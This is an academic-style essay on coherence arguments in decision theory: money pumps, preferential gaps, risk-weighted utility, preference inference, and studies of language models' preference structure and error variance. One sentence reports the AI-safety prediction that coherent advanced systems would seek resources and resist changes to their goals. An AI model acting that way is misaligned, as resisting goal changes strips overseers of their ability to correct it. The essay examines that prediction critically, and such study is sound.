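One objection to surprise minimisation is that agents would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. This is correct for an agent whose only standard is its own forecast. If we replace g with that forecast, the cross-entropy becomes the entropy of the predicted observations, so the agent prefers the act with the most predictable observations, regardless of its utilities. The safe act scores 0 and the risky act 0.673, but an act certain to lead to the worst outcome would also score 0.

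Levine mentions two standard answers to the dark-room objection, the goal distribution g and the information term. With the goal distribution at λ = 1, the certain worst outcome has a cross-entropy of 1.680, compared with 1.180 for the safe act. Someone who wants food and company will find an empty dark room surprising relative to g, however predictable the room is. This answers the objection by reintroducing preferences. Minimising surprise then explains the agent's behaviour only together with a particular g, which the principle does not determine.

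The information term alone is not a sufficient answer. If we keep the agent's own forecast in place of g and subtract the information term, we are left with the ambiguity, which is the entropy of the observation given the state. A dark room has no ambiguity, because its observations never vary. The agent is therefore indifferent between the dark room and an interesting place with clear observations, and has no reason to leave the room.

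The goal distribution g must also stay fixed when evidence changes the agent's forecasts. Otherwise, an agent that kept finding itself cold would normally learn to expect cold, and its surprise would disappear even if it never put on a coat. Millidge and colleagues explicitly separate goals from forecasts by using an accurate model for prediction and a copy of it biased towards what the agent wants. They point out that it would be hard to see how an agent with only the biased model could make accurate predictions. Beliefs and desires are then separate parts of the agent, as they are in expected utility theory.

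## Whether rationality requires coherence

Measures of coherence often treat a departure from expected-utility choice as a fault. This is fair only if rationality requires this kind of coherence. According to the best-known argument that it does, an agent that does not act like an expected-utility maximiser will sometimes give up things it wants and get nothing in return.

### The exploitation argument

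A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument has two premises:

- An agent that does not act like an expected-utility maximiser will follow a dominated strategy in some situations.
- A rational or sufficiently capable agent does not follow dominated strategies.

Philosophers and writers on AI safety draw different conclusions from the claim that a coherent agent acts as if it maximised expected utility. Philosophers usually conclude something about what rationality demands. Writers on AI safety usually predict that advanced AI systems will act this way, and infer that these systems would seek resources and resist changes to their goals. A demand of rationality can hold even if nobody meets it, but the prediction depends on how developers build and train AI systems.

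Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Besides the pizza cycle, he describes a trader who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. The trader swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. This leaves 5 apples and 1 orange, so the trader would have done better not to trade, whatever an orange is worth.

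His example for choices under uncertainty comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. But most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utilities fit both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires $1 million to have more than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million, and the second requires it to have less.

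To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a coin toss that decides whether a person gets nothing or plays one of the first two gambles, with a switch, initially set to 1A, determining which one. Before the toss, the person effectively faces the second pair, so they pay a penny to move the switch to 1B. If the toss allows them to play, they then face the first pair and pay another penny to move the switch back to 1A. If it doesn't, they get nothing and have lost a penny. In either case, they would have been better off leaving the switch alone.

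In an essay for the online encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky claims that failing to act like an expected-utility maximiser "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". He concedes in a footnote, however, that his examples are only intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* likewise presents circular preferences among pizzas as a sign that someone might be able to prove such a theorem.

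### What the theorems prove

None of the theorems that defenders usually cite establishes the first premise:

| Theorem | What it proves | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences that satisfy four axioms fit some utility function | A reason why preferences must satisfy the axioms |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results that also derive the agent's probabilities from its preferences | The same |
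| Dutch book | Credences that break the laws of probability allow a guaranteed loss | A link from credences to preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | A link to preferences and to losses |
| Wald's complete class theorem | An undominated policy maximises expected utility for some probability distribution | A reason why preferences must be complete and transitive |

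Yudkowsky considers Wald's theorem the real argument, and it is the only one in the table that connects dominated strategies with expected utility. However, avoiding dominated strategies guarantees only that some beliefs would justify an agent's acts, and these need not be the agent's own beliefs. In the safe-or-risky choice, neither act dominates the other, because the risky act is better in the favourable state and the safe act is better in the other. The safe act maximises expected utility if the favourable state has a probability below 0.5, and the risky act does if the probability is above 0.5. An agent that believes the probability is 0.4 and always takes the risky act therefore follows an undominated strategy, although it has a regret of 0.1.

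Wald's theorem also assumes that the agent can compare any two results. An agent with incomplete preferences cannot.

### Avoiding losses with incomplete preferences

Suppose an agent knows only that the risky act's chance of success is between 0.4 and 0.6. It prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility for every chance in this range. The safe act's expected utility is 0.5 and the risky act's is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the agent prefers neither.

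Philosophers call this lack of preference between the safe and risky acts a preferential gap, and the completeness axiom rules it out. It differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would form a preference if either option became slightly better or worse. This agent prefers the original safe act to one whose value is reduced to 0.49, but it still has no preference between the reduced safe act and the risky act.

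The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against such agents. Suppose the agent holds the safe act and gets an offer to swap it for the risky act. It has no preference against the swap, so it may accept. It then gets an offer to swap the risky act for the reduced safe act, and may accept again. If it accepts both offers, it has exchanged 0.5 for 0.49.

But the agent's preferences do not require it to accept both offers. It can follow a rule of never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the safe act, it refuses the reduced version and keeps the risky act. Refusing is consistent with its preferences, because it never preferred the reduced safe act to the risky one. The agent avoids the dominated strategy even though its preferences are incomplete, which is a counterexample to the first premise.

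The rule works more generally if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which offers it will get, and can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up an option X only if at least one later option is not worse than X. Suppose the rule then forbade a later option Y because Y is worse than X, and the agent preferred Y to everything the rule allowed. By transitivity, all the allowed options would also be worse than X. Every later option would then be worse than X, so the agent would not have given X up. The rule therefore never makes the agent act against a preference.

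The agent has to remember which options it has turned down. If it treats each day as a new decision, it can swap the safe act for the risky act on Monday, then swap the risky act for the reduced safe act on Tuesday, and lose the 0.01.

A defender of the first premise could reply that the agent still looks like an expected-utility maximiser. Someone who saw it accept the risky act and refuse the reduced safe act could attribute both choices to a belief that the chance of success is 0.55. But the agent has no such belief, and it could just as well have kept the safe act, which would fit a belief that the chance is 0.45. An observer can fit an expected-utility description only after the agent has chosen, so the description is little help in predicting the choice.

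### Does it matter what the agent turned down?

In his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson presents money pumps against violations of each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that preferences are complete, so they rely on his argument for completeness. That argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. On this view, the safe act is no longer available by the time of the second offer, so it should not affect whether the agent accepts the reduced version.

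This principle is attractive because people who let past choices govern present ones often do badly, as when they finish a dull film because they paid for the ticket. But the agent with a preferential gap loses nothing by considering its past choices. Its preferences leave the second choice open, so it can use its history to make that choice and avoid a loss.

Someone with cyclic preferences cannot escape so easily. In the pizza cycle, the person could refuse the last swap and stop at onion, but only by acting against their preference for mushroom over onion. The case against cycles is therefore stronger than the case against gaps.

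### A theorem without trades

John Wentworth and David Lorell defend coherence without appealing to trades or adversaries in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. In their setting, the present state and the agent's action determine the next state, and the agent values only the final state. They prove that some policies are optimal only if the agent values every final state equally.

Their simplest example is an agent that can move from any state to any other but always stays where it is. If it starts in state 1, it stays there although it could have moved to state 2, so state 1 must be at least as good as state 2. If it starts in state 2, the same reasoning shows that state 2 must be at least as good as state 1. This holds for every pair, so all the states must be equally good.

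The proof of the general result works backwards from the final states. The value of an earlier state is the value of the best final state that the agent can reach from it. If an optimal policy sometimes chooses state s over state t and sometimes t over s when both are available at the same step, s and t must have equal value. The final states that the agent reaches from s and from t must therefore be equally good. A policy is optimal only for trivial values exactly when a chain of such equalities connects all the final states.

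The result also extends to approximately optimal policies. If a policy always comes within ε of the best achievable value, a reversal implies that the two final states differ in value by at most ε.

The theorem shows that an agent can waste opportunities even if nobody exploits it, which answers the objection that nobody will bother to run a money pump. It also shows why values must be assigned to final states. If they could be assigned to every step along the way, any policy would be optimal for some values.

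But the theorem excludes very few policies. It excludes a policy only if the equalities connect every final state, so an agent whose choices reverse among 999 of 1,000 final states can still be optimal for some non-trivial values. The theorem also doesn't exclude the agent with a preferential gap. Suppose that agent can reach the safe act, the risky act and the reduced safe act from any of the three. It keeps the safe act or the risky act if it has either, and exchanges the reduced safe act for the safe act. This policy is optimal if the safe and risky acts are each worth 1 and the reduced safe act is worth 0.

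Wentworth and Lorell say the most important limitation of their theorem in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* is that it leaves out uncertainty. The theorem concerns values but not probabilities, so it cannot show that an agent must maximise expected utility. If the agent cannot see the current state, the proof fails completely. They expect the main lesson to generalise, but have not proved that it does. In a comment, a reader objects that the theorem assumes an agent that cares about outcomes in a particular way, and asks why we should expect a superintelligent AI system to be one.

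### Coherence without expected utility

Even an agent with complete and transitive preferences need not maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends an alternative in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her theory, two agents with the same beliefs and utilities can reasonably differ in how much weight they give to securing a good minimum compared with the chance of something better. If the possible utilities, from lowest to highest, are u₁ to uₙ, the risk-weighted expected utility of an act is

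REU = u₁ + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ r(probability of getting at least uᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p, the agent gives less weight to improvements it may not get.

Take r(p) = p/(2 − p), and suppose the risky act has a 0.6 chance of success. Its expected utility is 0.6, but its risk-weighted utility is 0.6/1.4, or 0.429, so the agent takes the safe act. It would take the risky act only if the chance of success were above two thirds. The same function also fits both of the common preferences in Allais's problem if the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 0.85 and 1:

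| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: $1 million for certain | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 1B: 90% chance of $5 million | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| 2A: 50% chance of $1 million | 0.425 | 0.283 |
| 2B: 45% chance of $5 million | 0.450 | 0.290 |

This agent violates the independence axiom, but its beliefs, preferences and actions fit together because it has consistent probabilities and a complete, transitive ranking of gambles, and it acts on both. A score that compares it with an expected-utility maximiser would still rate it as incoherent. In the safe-or-risky choice with a 0.6 chance of success, a policy of always taking the safe act would have a divergence of 5.007 nats from the softmax policy with λ = 0.02.

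Yudkowsky's switch exploits this agent only if it fails to think ahead. If it foresees that it would move the switch back after the toss, it will not pay the first penny, and so gets gamble 2A, which it values at 0.283. If it can commit to leaving the switch at 1B, it gets gamble 2B, which it values at 0.290. Neither strategy is dominated.

However, the agent that thinks ahead misses the gamble it prefers, and the committed agent has to act against its preference for 1A if the game goes ahead. The agent that thinks ahead would give up as much as 0.007 in risk-weighted utility for a lock on the switch, which would only remove one of its own later options. An expected-utility maximiser in the same position would have no use for the lock. This counts in favour of the independence axiom, but it is a weaker point than the claim that every violation leads to a dominated strategy.

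### The costs of being coherent

An agent also needs time and computing power to be coherent, and may have better uses for them. Fifty yes-or-no decisions have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations. If the value of each decision depends on the others, finding the best combination may be impractical. In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2022), the economist Modibo Camara considers only choices that an agent could compute in a reasonable time. Under standard conjectures about which problems are hard, he shows that an agent whose choices satisfy the expected-utility axioms must act as if it split a large decision into smaller ones and solved them separately. He also shows that an agent can do better by its own objective if it uses heuristics that look irrational.

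A useful heuristic can do worse when it has more options. Suppose an agency can open two clinics and wants to serve as many of six villages as possible. Site A would serve villages 1, 2, 3 and 4, site B would serve 1, 2 and 5, and site C would serve 3, 4 and 6. A quick method is to pick the site that serves the most villages and then the one that adds the most. This selects A and then B or C, which serves five villages. Without site A, the method would select B and C and serve all six. An extra option would never make an agent that maximised the number of villages served do worse. But with two clinics the quick method always serves at least three quarters of the best possible number, and it remains fast with thousands of sites.

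The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that the exploitation argument fails as a prediction about advanced AI. One reason to doubt the prediction is that checking for an inconsistency may use up more utility than it saves, since an agent may never meet many of the situations in which it could be exploited. Suppose an inconsistency would lose the agent 0.01 units of utility when it mattered, and it mattered in one decision out of a thousand. The expected loss is 0.00001 units per decision, so a rational agent could knowingly leave the inconsistency in place if checking for it would use up more than that.

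Wentworth and Lorell point out that inconsistent agents can waste opportunities, which can happen even without a trader looking to exploit them. How often inconsistencies matter depends on the agent's environment. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, but replies that a very powerful AI system could still look coherent to us because humans might be unable to see its mistakes. That may be true, but it concerns our ability to find the mistakes, and the system could still be making them.

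### Preferences in larger language models

If capable agents become more coherent, language models might already show it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's choices between described outcomes fit a single utility function. They sampled the choices independently, so a model could not make its answers agree by looking back at earlier ones. They also tested whether a model's utility for a gamble matched the average utility of its outcomes.

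Coherence is a demanding standard for a model that answers at random. Three outcomes form three pairs, which allow eight possible patterns of choice. Two of these patterns are cycles, so random answers produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues report that current models' preferences are highly structured, and that this structure emerges with scale.

The Center for AI Safety, where several of the researchers work, says in AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* that the result challenges the view that a model's outputs merely reflect biases in its training data. But training data could also teach a model to answer consistently, so consistency does not show which explanation is right. The test also required the models to pick one of two options even if they had a preferential gap, so the results cannot show that their preferences are complete.

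The wording of the questions may matter too. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences language models expressed were highly unstable across presentation formats. A utility function that fits the answers given in one format may therefore fail to predict those given in another.

### Variance in language models' errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study a different property. They ask whether a model that makes mistakes makes the same mistake each time or a different one. They divide the error into bias, which comes from the model's average answer, and variance, which comes from differences between its answers to the same question:

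error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

For multiple-choice questions, error is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The average answer is the geometric mean of the sampled probabilities, scaled to sum to 1, and variance is the average KL divergence of the samples from it. This variance equals the inconsistency of a probabilistic dependency graph that contains all the samples and divides a total weight of 1 equally among them.

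Dividing by the error, however, makes the measure depend on what actually happens. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.5 in one sample and 0.9 in another. The geometric mean gives 0.75, and the variance is 0.112 nats whether or not it rains. If it rains, the error is 0.399 and the error-incoherence is 0.28. If it stays dry, the error is 1.498 and the error-incoherence is 0.07.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, questions about the models' own attitudes to safety, and 500 real software problems from SWE-bench. In all these settings, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took.

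Harder questions usually take longer, which could explain the trend. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues also split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer samples had higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this result, but other explanations remain possible. On some questions, a short argument may support only one or two of the answers, while longer arguments can support any of them. The extra variance would then come from the questions, not from models tending to lose track as they reason.

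As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Gemma3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama3 models were an exception on the hardest questions.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The paper also includes an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to rank entities as less coherent if the first group had ranked them as more intelligent. With eleven raters, this is mainly evidence about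 how people use the two words.

A larger reasoning budget reduced error-incoherence slightly, except for Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced it much more, because the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. But an agent that acts in the world often cannot average over repeated attempts, because it cannot undo the first one.

The strongest published criticism is of the measure itself. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) points out that a model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance would score as highly incoherent even though it almost never failed, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would score as coherent. On the software tests, a model that passes a test with probability p has a squared error of 1 − p, a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence on that test, which is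 variance divided by squared error, is therefore p, so a model that passes 99% of the time scores 0.99 and one that always fails scores 0.

A larger model that starts to solve problems it always failed before therefore tends to become more incoherent by this measure, which may explain part of the rise on the hardest questions. This effect does not explain the trend with length, because the models generally made more errors on longer tasks.

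The critic also objects to the paper's emphasis on cases where larger models were more incoherent. When questions were grouped by difficulty, the error-incoherence of Gemma3 models fell with size in four of the five groups. The small networks' errors in the imitation task also do not resemble a misaligned goal, because those networks were unable to follow the algorithm. In a reply to the critique, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and Hägele and colleagues now describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. They call the trend with length their most robust finding.

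They still take their results as evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they believe the training objectives for their tasks were close to what the designers intended. If an objective were badly wrong, they would expect bias to dominate as models became more capable, because a better model would pursue the wrong objective more reliably.

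### Two kinds of coherence

*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* measure different things, although they seem to disagree about whether larger models are more coherent. *Utility Engineering* compares a model's choices across different pairs of outcomes, which requires no correct answers. *The Hot Mess of AI* compares a model's repeated answers to the same question and uses a correct answer to calculate the error.

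A model could have well-structured preferences and still score highly on error-incoherence. If its choices follow a softmax policy with λ = 0.1 for every pair of options, their frequencies fit one utility function, so its preferences are well structured. In the safe-or-risky choice, it takes the safe act 73.1% of the time. If we count the safe act as correct and use squared error, its error-incoherence is 0.731. Preferences could therefore become more structured with scale while errors became less consistent.

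Neither result is direct evidence for the exploitation argument, which concerns what an agent gives up over a sequence of choices. To test the argument, a researcher could offer a model the safe act, then offer to swap it for the risky act, and then offer to swap the risky act for the reduced safe act. A model that often ended with the reduced safe act would be following a dominated strategy, even if its separate answers fitted a utility function. If larger models did this less often, that would support the prediction that capable agents avoid dominated strategies. But a model with incomplete preferences could also pass the test if its choices took account of the options it had already turned down.

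## Whether coherence is enough for rationality

An agent can avoid every dominated strategy and still have false beliefs or terrible aims. A more basic problem with treating coherence as a test of rationality is that an observer who is free to choose the utility function can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility.

### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for such a utility function. Let h be the history of everything that has happened so far and a the next act:

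U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy takes a after h, and 0 otherwise

The agent's own policy scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better.

Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches left, right and right again, for no purpose. A utility function U assigns one point to a first twitch to the left, one to a twitch to the right that follows a left twitch, and one to a twitch to the right that follows a left and then a right. The robot scores all three points, and any other sequence of twitches would score less. It therefore maximises its expected utility, although it achieves nothing.

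The recipe also works for the agent that gives the risky act a 0.4 chance of success and takes it every time. If the observer assigns a utility of 1 to taking the risky act, whatever the result, the agent's regret is zero. A coherence score is therefore meaningless if the observer may choose the goal after seeing the behaviour.

Shah uses the construction to challenge the prediction that advanced AI systems would look coherent to us and would therefore pursue goals in the way that makes expected-utility maximisers seem dangerous. The twitching robot is also an expected-utility maximiser, so coherence alone does not imply this kind of goal pursuit. People might still build goal-directed systems for other reasons, which Shah treats as a separate question.

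We can use the same freedom to excuse preferences between gambles. In Allais's problem, no utilities for sums of money fit both of the common preferences. But perhaps getting nothing is worse for someone who has just turned down a certain million. That outcome could have a utility of −0.6, while getting nothing in the other gambles has a utility of 0, and $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0.85 and 1, as before. Both preferences then maximise expected utility, because the 90% chance of $5 million is worth 0.9 − 0.06 = 0.84, less than the 0.85 of the certain $1 million, and the 45% chance of $5 million is worth 0.45, more than the 0.425 of the 50% chance of $1 million.

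### Restricting what the agent can value

Coherence is a real constraint only if we limit what counts as an outcome. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), compares defining an outcome as a world-state, which is a snapshot of the universe at one moment, with defining it as a world-trajectory, which is the course of events from beginning to end.

His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are trajectories, the traveller may simply like round trips. If outcomes are states, each city has a fixed value V, which includes whatever the traveller can do from there. Measuring value in dollars, the three payments require

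V(San Jose) ≥ V(San Francisco) + 50

V(Berkeley) ≥ V(San Jose) + 50

V(San Francisco) ≥ V(Berkeley) + 50

Together these imply that San Francisco is worth at least $150 more than itself, so the traveller is incoherent.

No coherence theorem requires an agent to value states and not trajectories, and Ngo argues that this restriction excludes reasonable goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. Perhaps no snapshot of the world would show whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost. A musician may want to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest. Many moral rules concern both a result and how someone brings it about.

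The restriction can also fail to exclude anything. The traveller returns to San Francisco a little older and with new memories, so the final state differs from the one he left. If V can depend on such differences, the three inequalities no longer conflict. An observer can ignore the differences only by deciding which features of the world matter. Ngo concludes that an openly subjective notion of goal-directedness would be better than a formal notion of coherence. He later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

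Wentworth and Lorell's theorem avoids some of this trouble by giving value only to the final state. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* compares this restriction to one in physics. With the right arrangement of charges, any electric field is possible, but where there are no charges, the field must satisfy strict equations. Similarly, an agent's behaviour tells us about its coherence when what it values is far from its present choices. This is a good reason to test agents on long tasks with results that matter to them, but this assumes we already know roughly which results those are.

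Another repair is to penalise complicated utility functions. Suppose the robot on the floor makes 1,000 random twitches. Listing them takes 1,000 bits, and a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches takes at least as many, so attributing a goal to the robot saves no bits. Now suppose another robot makes 1,000 moves in a maze, each in one of four directions, and always takes the only direct route to a charger. Listing its moves takes up to 2,000 bits. But if the maze has 1,024 squares, 10 bits can specify the charger's position, and a short planning program can work out the moves.

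This repair assumes that real goals are simple and that we have a suitable language for measuring simplicity. It also allows some behaviour that hardly seems goal-directed. For example, an agent that always picks the option labelled "A", whatever that option is, has a very short utility function.

### Pressure towards coherence

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez agrees that Shah's argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace (2021) develops a similar objection in detail in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She grants that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but argues that it can make some behaviour more likely.

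Grace's argument depends on the difference between looking coherent and being coherent. An observer may treat a twitching creature as coherent by supposing that it wants to twitch in exactly that way. But if the creature has actual internal preferences and they conflict, it has a reason to change them, and its behaviour will change too. Grace compares this to two couples in parked cars. One couple are enjoying each other's company, while the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but we expect the second to move once the couple settle their argument.

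The pressure can come from the agent itself, from the people or selection processes that produce it, or from competition with more coherent agents. Grace also argues that an agent that resolves a conflict will usually end up with preferences close to its original ones. Suppose a creature will trade anything between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one. It is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start valuing a particular sequence of trades. It will then waste less, and so pursue its original aims more effectively.

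If the creature buys a red ball for fifteen blue balls and sells it for ten, it loses five. But its range of prices is not necessarily a fault, because an agent that remembers what it has turned down can avoid such losses without settling on a single price, as the agent with a preferential gap did. Pressure to avoid waste therefore need not turn an agent into an expected-utility maximiser.

Grace herself notes several limits to the argument. It is unclear whether coherence arguments apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences. Humans are still inconsistent in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure towards coherence cannot be very strong in every case. Some strange preferences are also coherent. A creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no internal conflict to resolve, but its owner, who would not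 trade that many blue balls for a red one, may still want to correct it.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Grace's reply requires an agent to have preferences distinct from its behaviour, and so does any score that compares the two. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot recover these preferences from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

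An agent can be modelled as a reward function R, which represents its goal, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. More observation cannot help the observer identify the reward function, since the observer can already predict everything the agent does.

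In the safe-or-risky choice, two explanations of the same behaviour can disagree completely. Max has the usual utilities, 0, 0.5 and 1, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Min has the opposite utilities, 0, −0.5 and −1, so its favourite outcome is Max's least favourite. But Min is also perfectly irrational and chooses the act with the lowest expected utility, which is the same act Max chooses.

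| Chance of success | Max's expected utilities (safe, risky) | Min's expected utilities (safe, risky) | Both choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5, 0.4 | −0.5, −0.4 | Safe |
| 0.7 | 0.5, 0.7 | −0.5, −0.7 | Risky |

Max and Min make the same choice at every chance of success. Max's regret is always zero, while Min's is as large as possible, at 0.1 in the first row and 0.2 in the second. The same behaviour therefore gets the best coherence score under one explanation and the worst under the other.

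The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose a helper can give it one of the three outcomes directly. The best outcome for Max is the worst for Min, so wrongly guessing which agent it is loses a full unit of utility. The middle outcome is safer, but it loses 0.5 for either agent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a similar general result by Everitt and colleagues. For any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

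A preference for simple explanations does little to help choose between Max and Min. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A programmer can turn Max into Min by replacing "highest" with "lowest" in the planner and putting a minus sign in front of the goal, so the two programs are about equally long.

Simplicity also favours empty explanations. One pairs a planner that outputs the observed behaviour whatever the goal with a goal that assigns no value to anything. Another pairs a planner that always takes the act with the highest immediate reward with Shah's function U as the reward. Any explanation that reproduces the behaviour contains enough information to calculate it, and a few more instructions turn that calculation into one of these empty explanations. They can therefore be only slightly longer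 than the simplest explanation.

A penalty on complexity can therefore show that behaviour has a compact pattern without determining which goal produced it. The robot's moves in the maze have a short description because they all lead to the charger. But given that description, "it wants to make whatever moves it makes" is nearly as short.

A realistic explanation of a human being is probably much longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include such facts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation is longer, but do not prove it. The results they do prove assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could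 invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol.

An engineer might object that Min is just Max under another name, since many machines minimise a stored number that we call a cost, not a goal they fail to achieve. The objection seems right for a machine whose goals consist only of that number. But people can want things that their choices fail to bring about, and an observer who assumes otherwise will mistake their errors for what they want.

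Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the inference needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone has made a mistake. An observer could assume that the agent is rational, but that would make a coherence score circular, as would basing the score on a world model extracted from the same behaviour.

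### A coherent agent with a wrong map

Even if an observer knew an agent's beliefs and goals exactly, a perfect fit between them and its acts would not guarantee success. Suppose a delivery robot serves two villages, East and West. Its map swaps their names, and the robot is certain that the map is right, so it takes every parcel to the wrong village. Its behaviour is still exactly what its world model and goal imply, so the gap between them is zero.

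Because the robot is certain, it cannot learn from its failures. Under Bayes's rule, a probability of zero stays at zero.

A second robot starts with a 1% probability that the names are swapped. It knows that customers' reports are right 90% of the time, so each complaint multiplies the odds of a swap by nine. The probability rises to 8% after one complaint, 45% after two and 88% after three, and the robot then reverses its routes.

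A third robot also starts at 1%, but it believes that customers complain about 90% of correct deliveries and only 10% of wrong ones. Each complaint divides the odds of a swap by nine, so after three the probability is about one in 72,000. This robot follows Bayes's rule as faithfully as the second did, yet it grows more confident as it receives more evidence of its mistake.

All three robots have coherent probabilities and act on them at every stage, so we need a standard other than coherence to tell them apart. The obvious candidates are accuracy, regret under the real probabilities, and response to evidence. These can disagree. Suppose the risky act succeeded in 40 of the last 100 attempts, but this time, for a reason no agent could know, its real chance is 0.7. The safe act still gives 0.5.

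| Agent | Belief | Act | Regret by its own belief | Error of its belief | Real regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the record | 0.4 | Safe | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Follows the record but acts against it | 0.4 | Risky | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Guesses that the chance has risen | 0.7 | Risky | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the record | 0.1 | Safe | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Accuracy and real regret both favour the agent that guessed, although it had no reason for its belief. Real regret also ranks the incoherent agent above the one that followed the record. Coherence rules out only the agent that acts against its own belief, and does not distinguish a belief based on a hundred attempts from one based on nothing.

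To be rational, an agent must therefore respond to evidence as well as be coherent. Accuracy and real regret matter more for deciding whether to trust it with a task. These standards converge over many decisions. If 40% of similar attempts succeed, an agent that always guesses 0.7 will keep taking the risky act and lose 0.1 on average each time.

Response to evidence is the hardest of these to score because it requires a view of what the evidence supports. Someone who moves from the record to a belief of 0.4 assumes that the next attempt will resemble earlier ones, and that assumption does not follow from the laws of probability. *Rationality of Belief*, by the economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, notes that defining rational belief by internal consistency lets a theory apply to a wide array of beliefs but leaves out where beliefs come from. In an experiment, a researcher can partly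 avoid this difficulty by producing the evidence with a known process, such as draws from an urn, and comparing the agent's change of belief with the correct change for that process.

### Structural and substantive rationality

Philosophers call this the distinction between structural and substantive rationality. Structural rationality is the fit among an agent's attitudes, such as its beliefs, preferences and intentions. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to reasons, including evidence. The robot that remains certain of its map after a hundred complaints is structurally rational but substantively irrational.

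Philosophers have long disputed whether goals can also be substantively irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preferences can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory, but many philosophers consider them irrational. Followers of David Hume reply that reason can criticise only the means to an end. If they are right, coherence covers a larger part of rationality, but it still doesn't cover how people respond to evidence.

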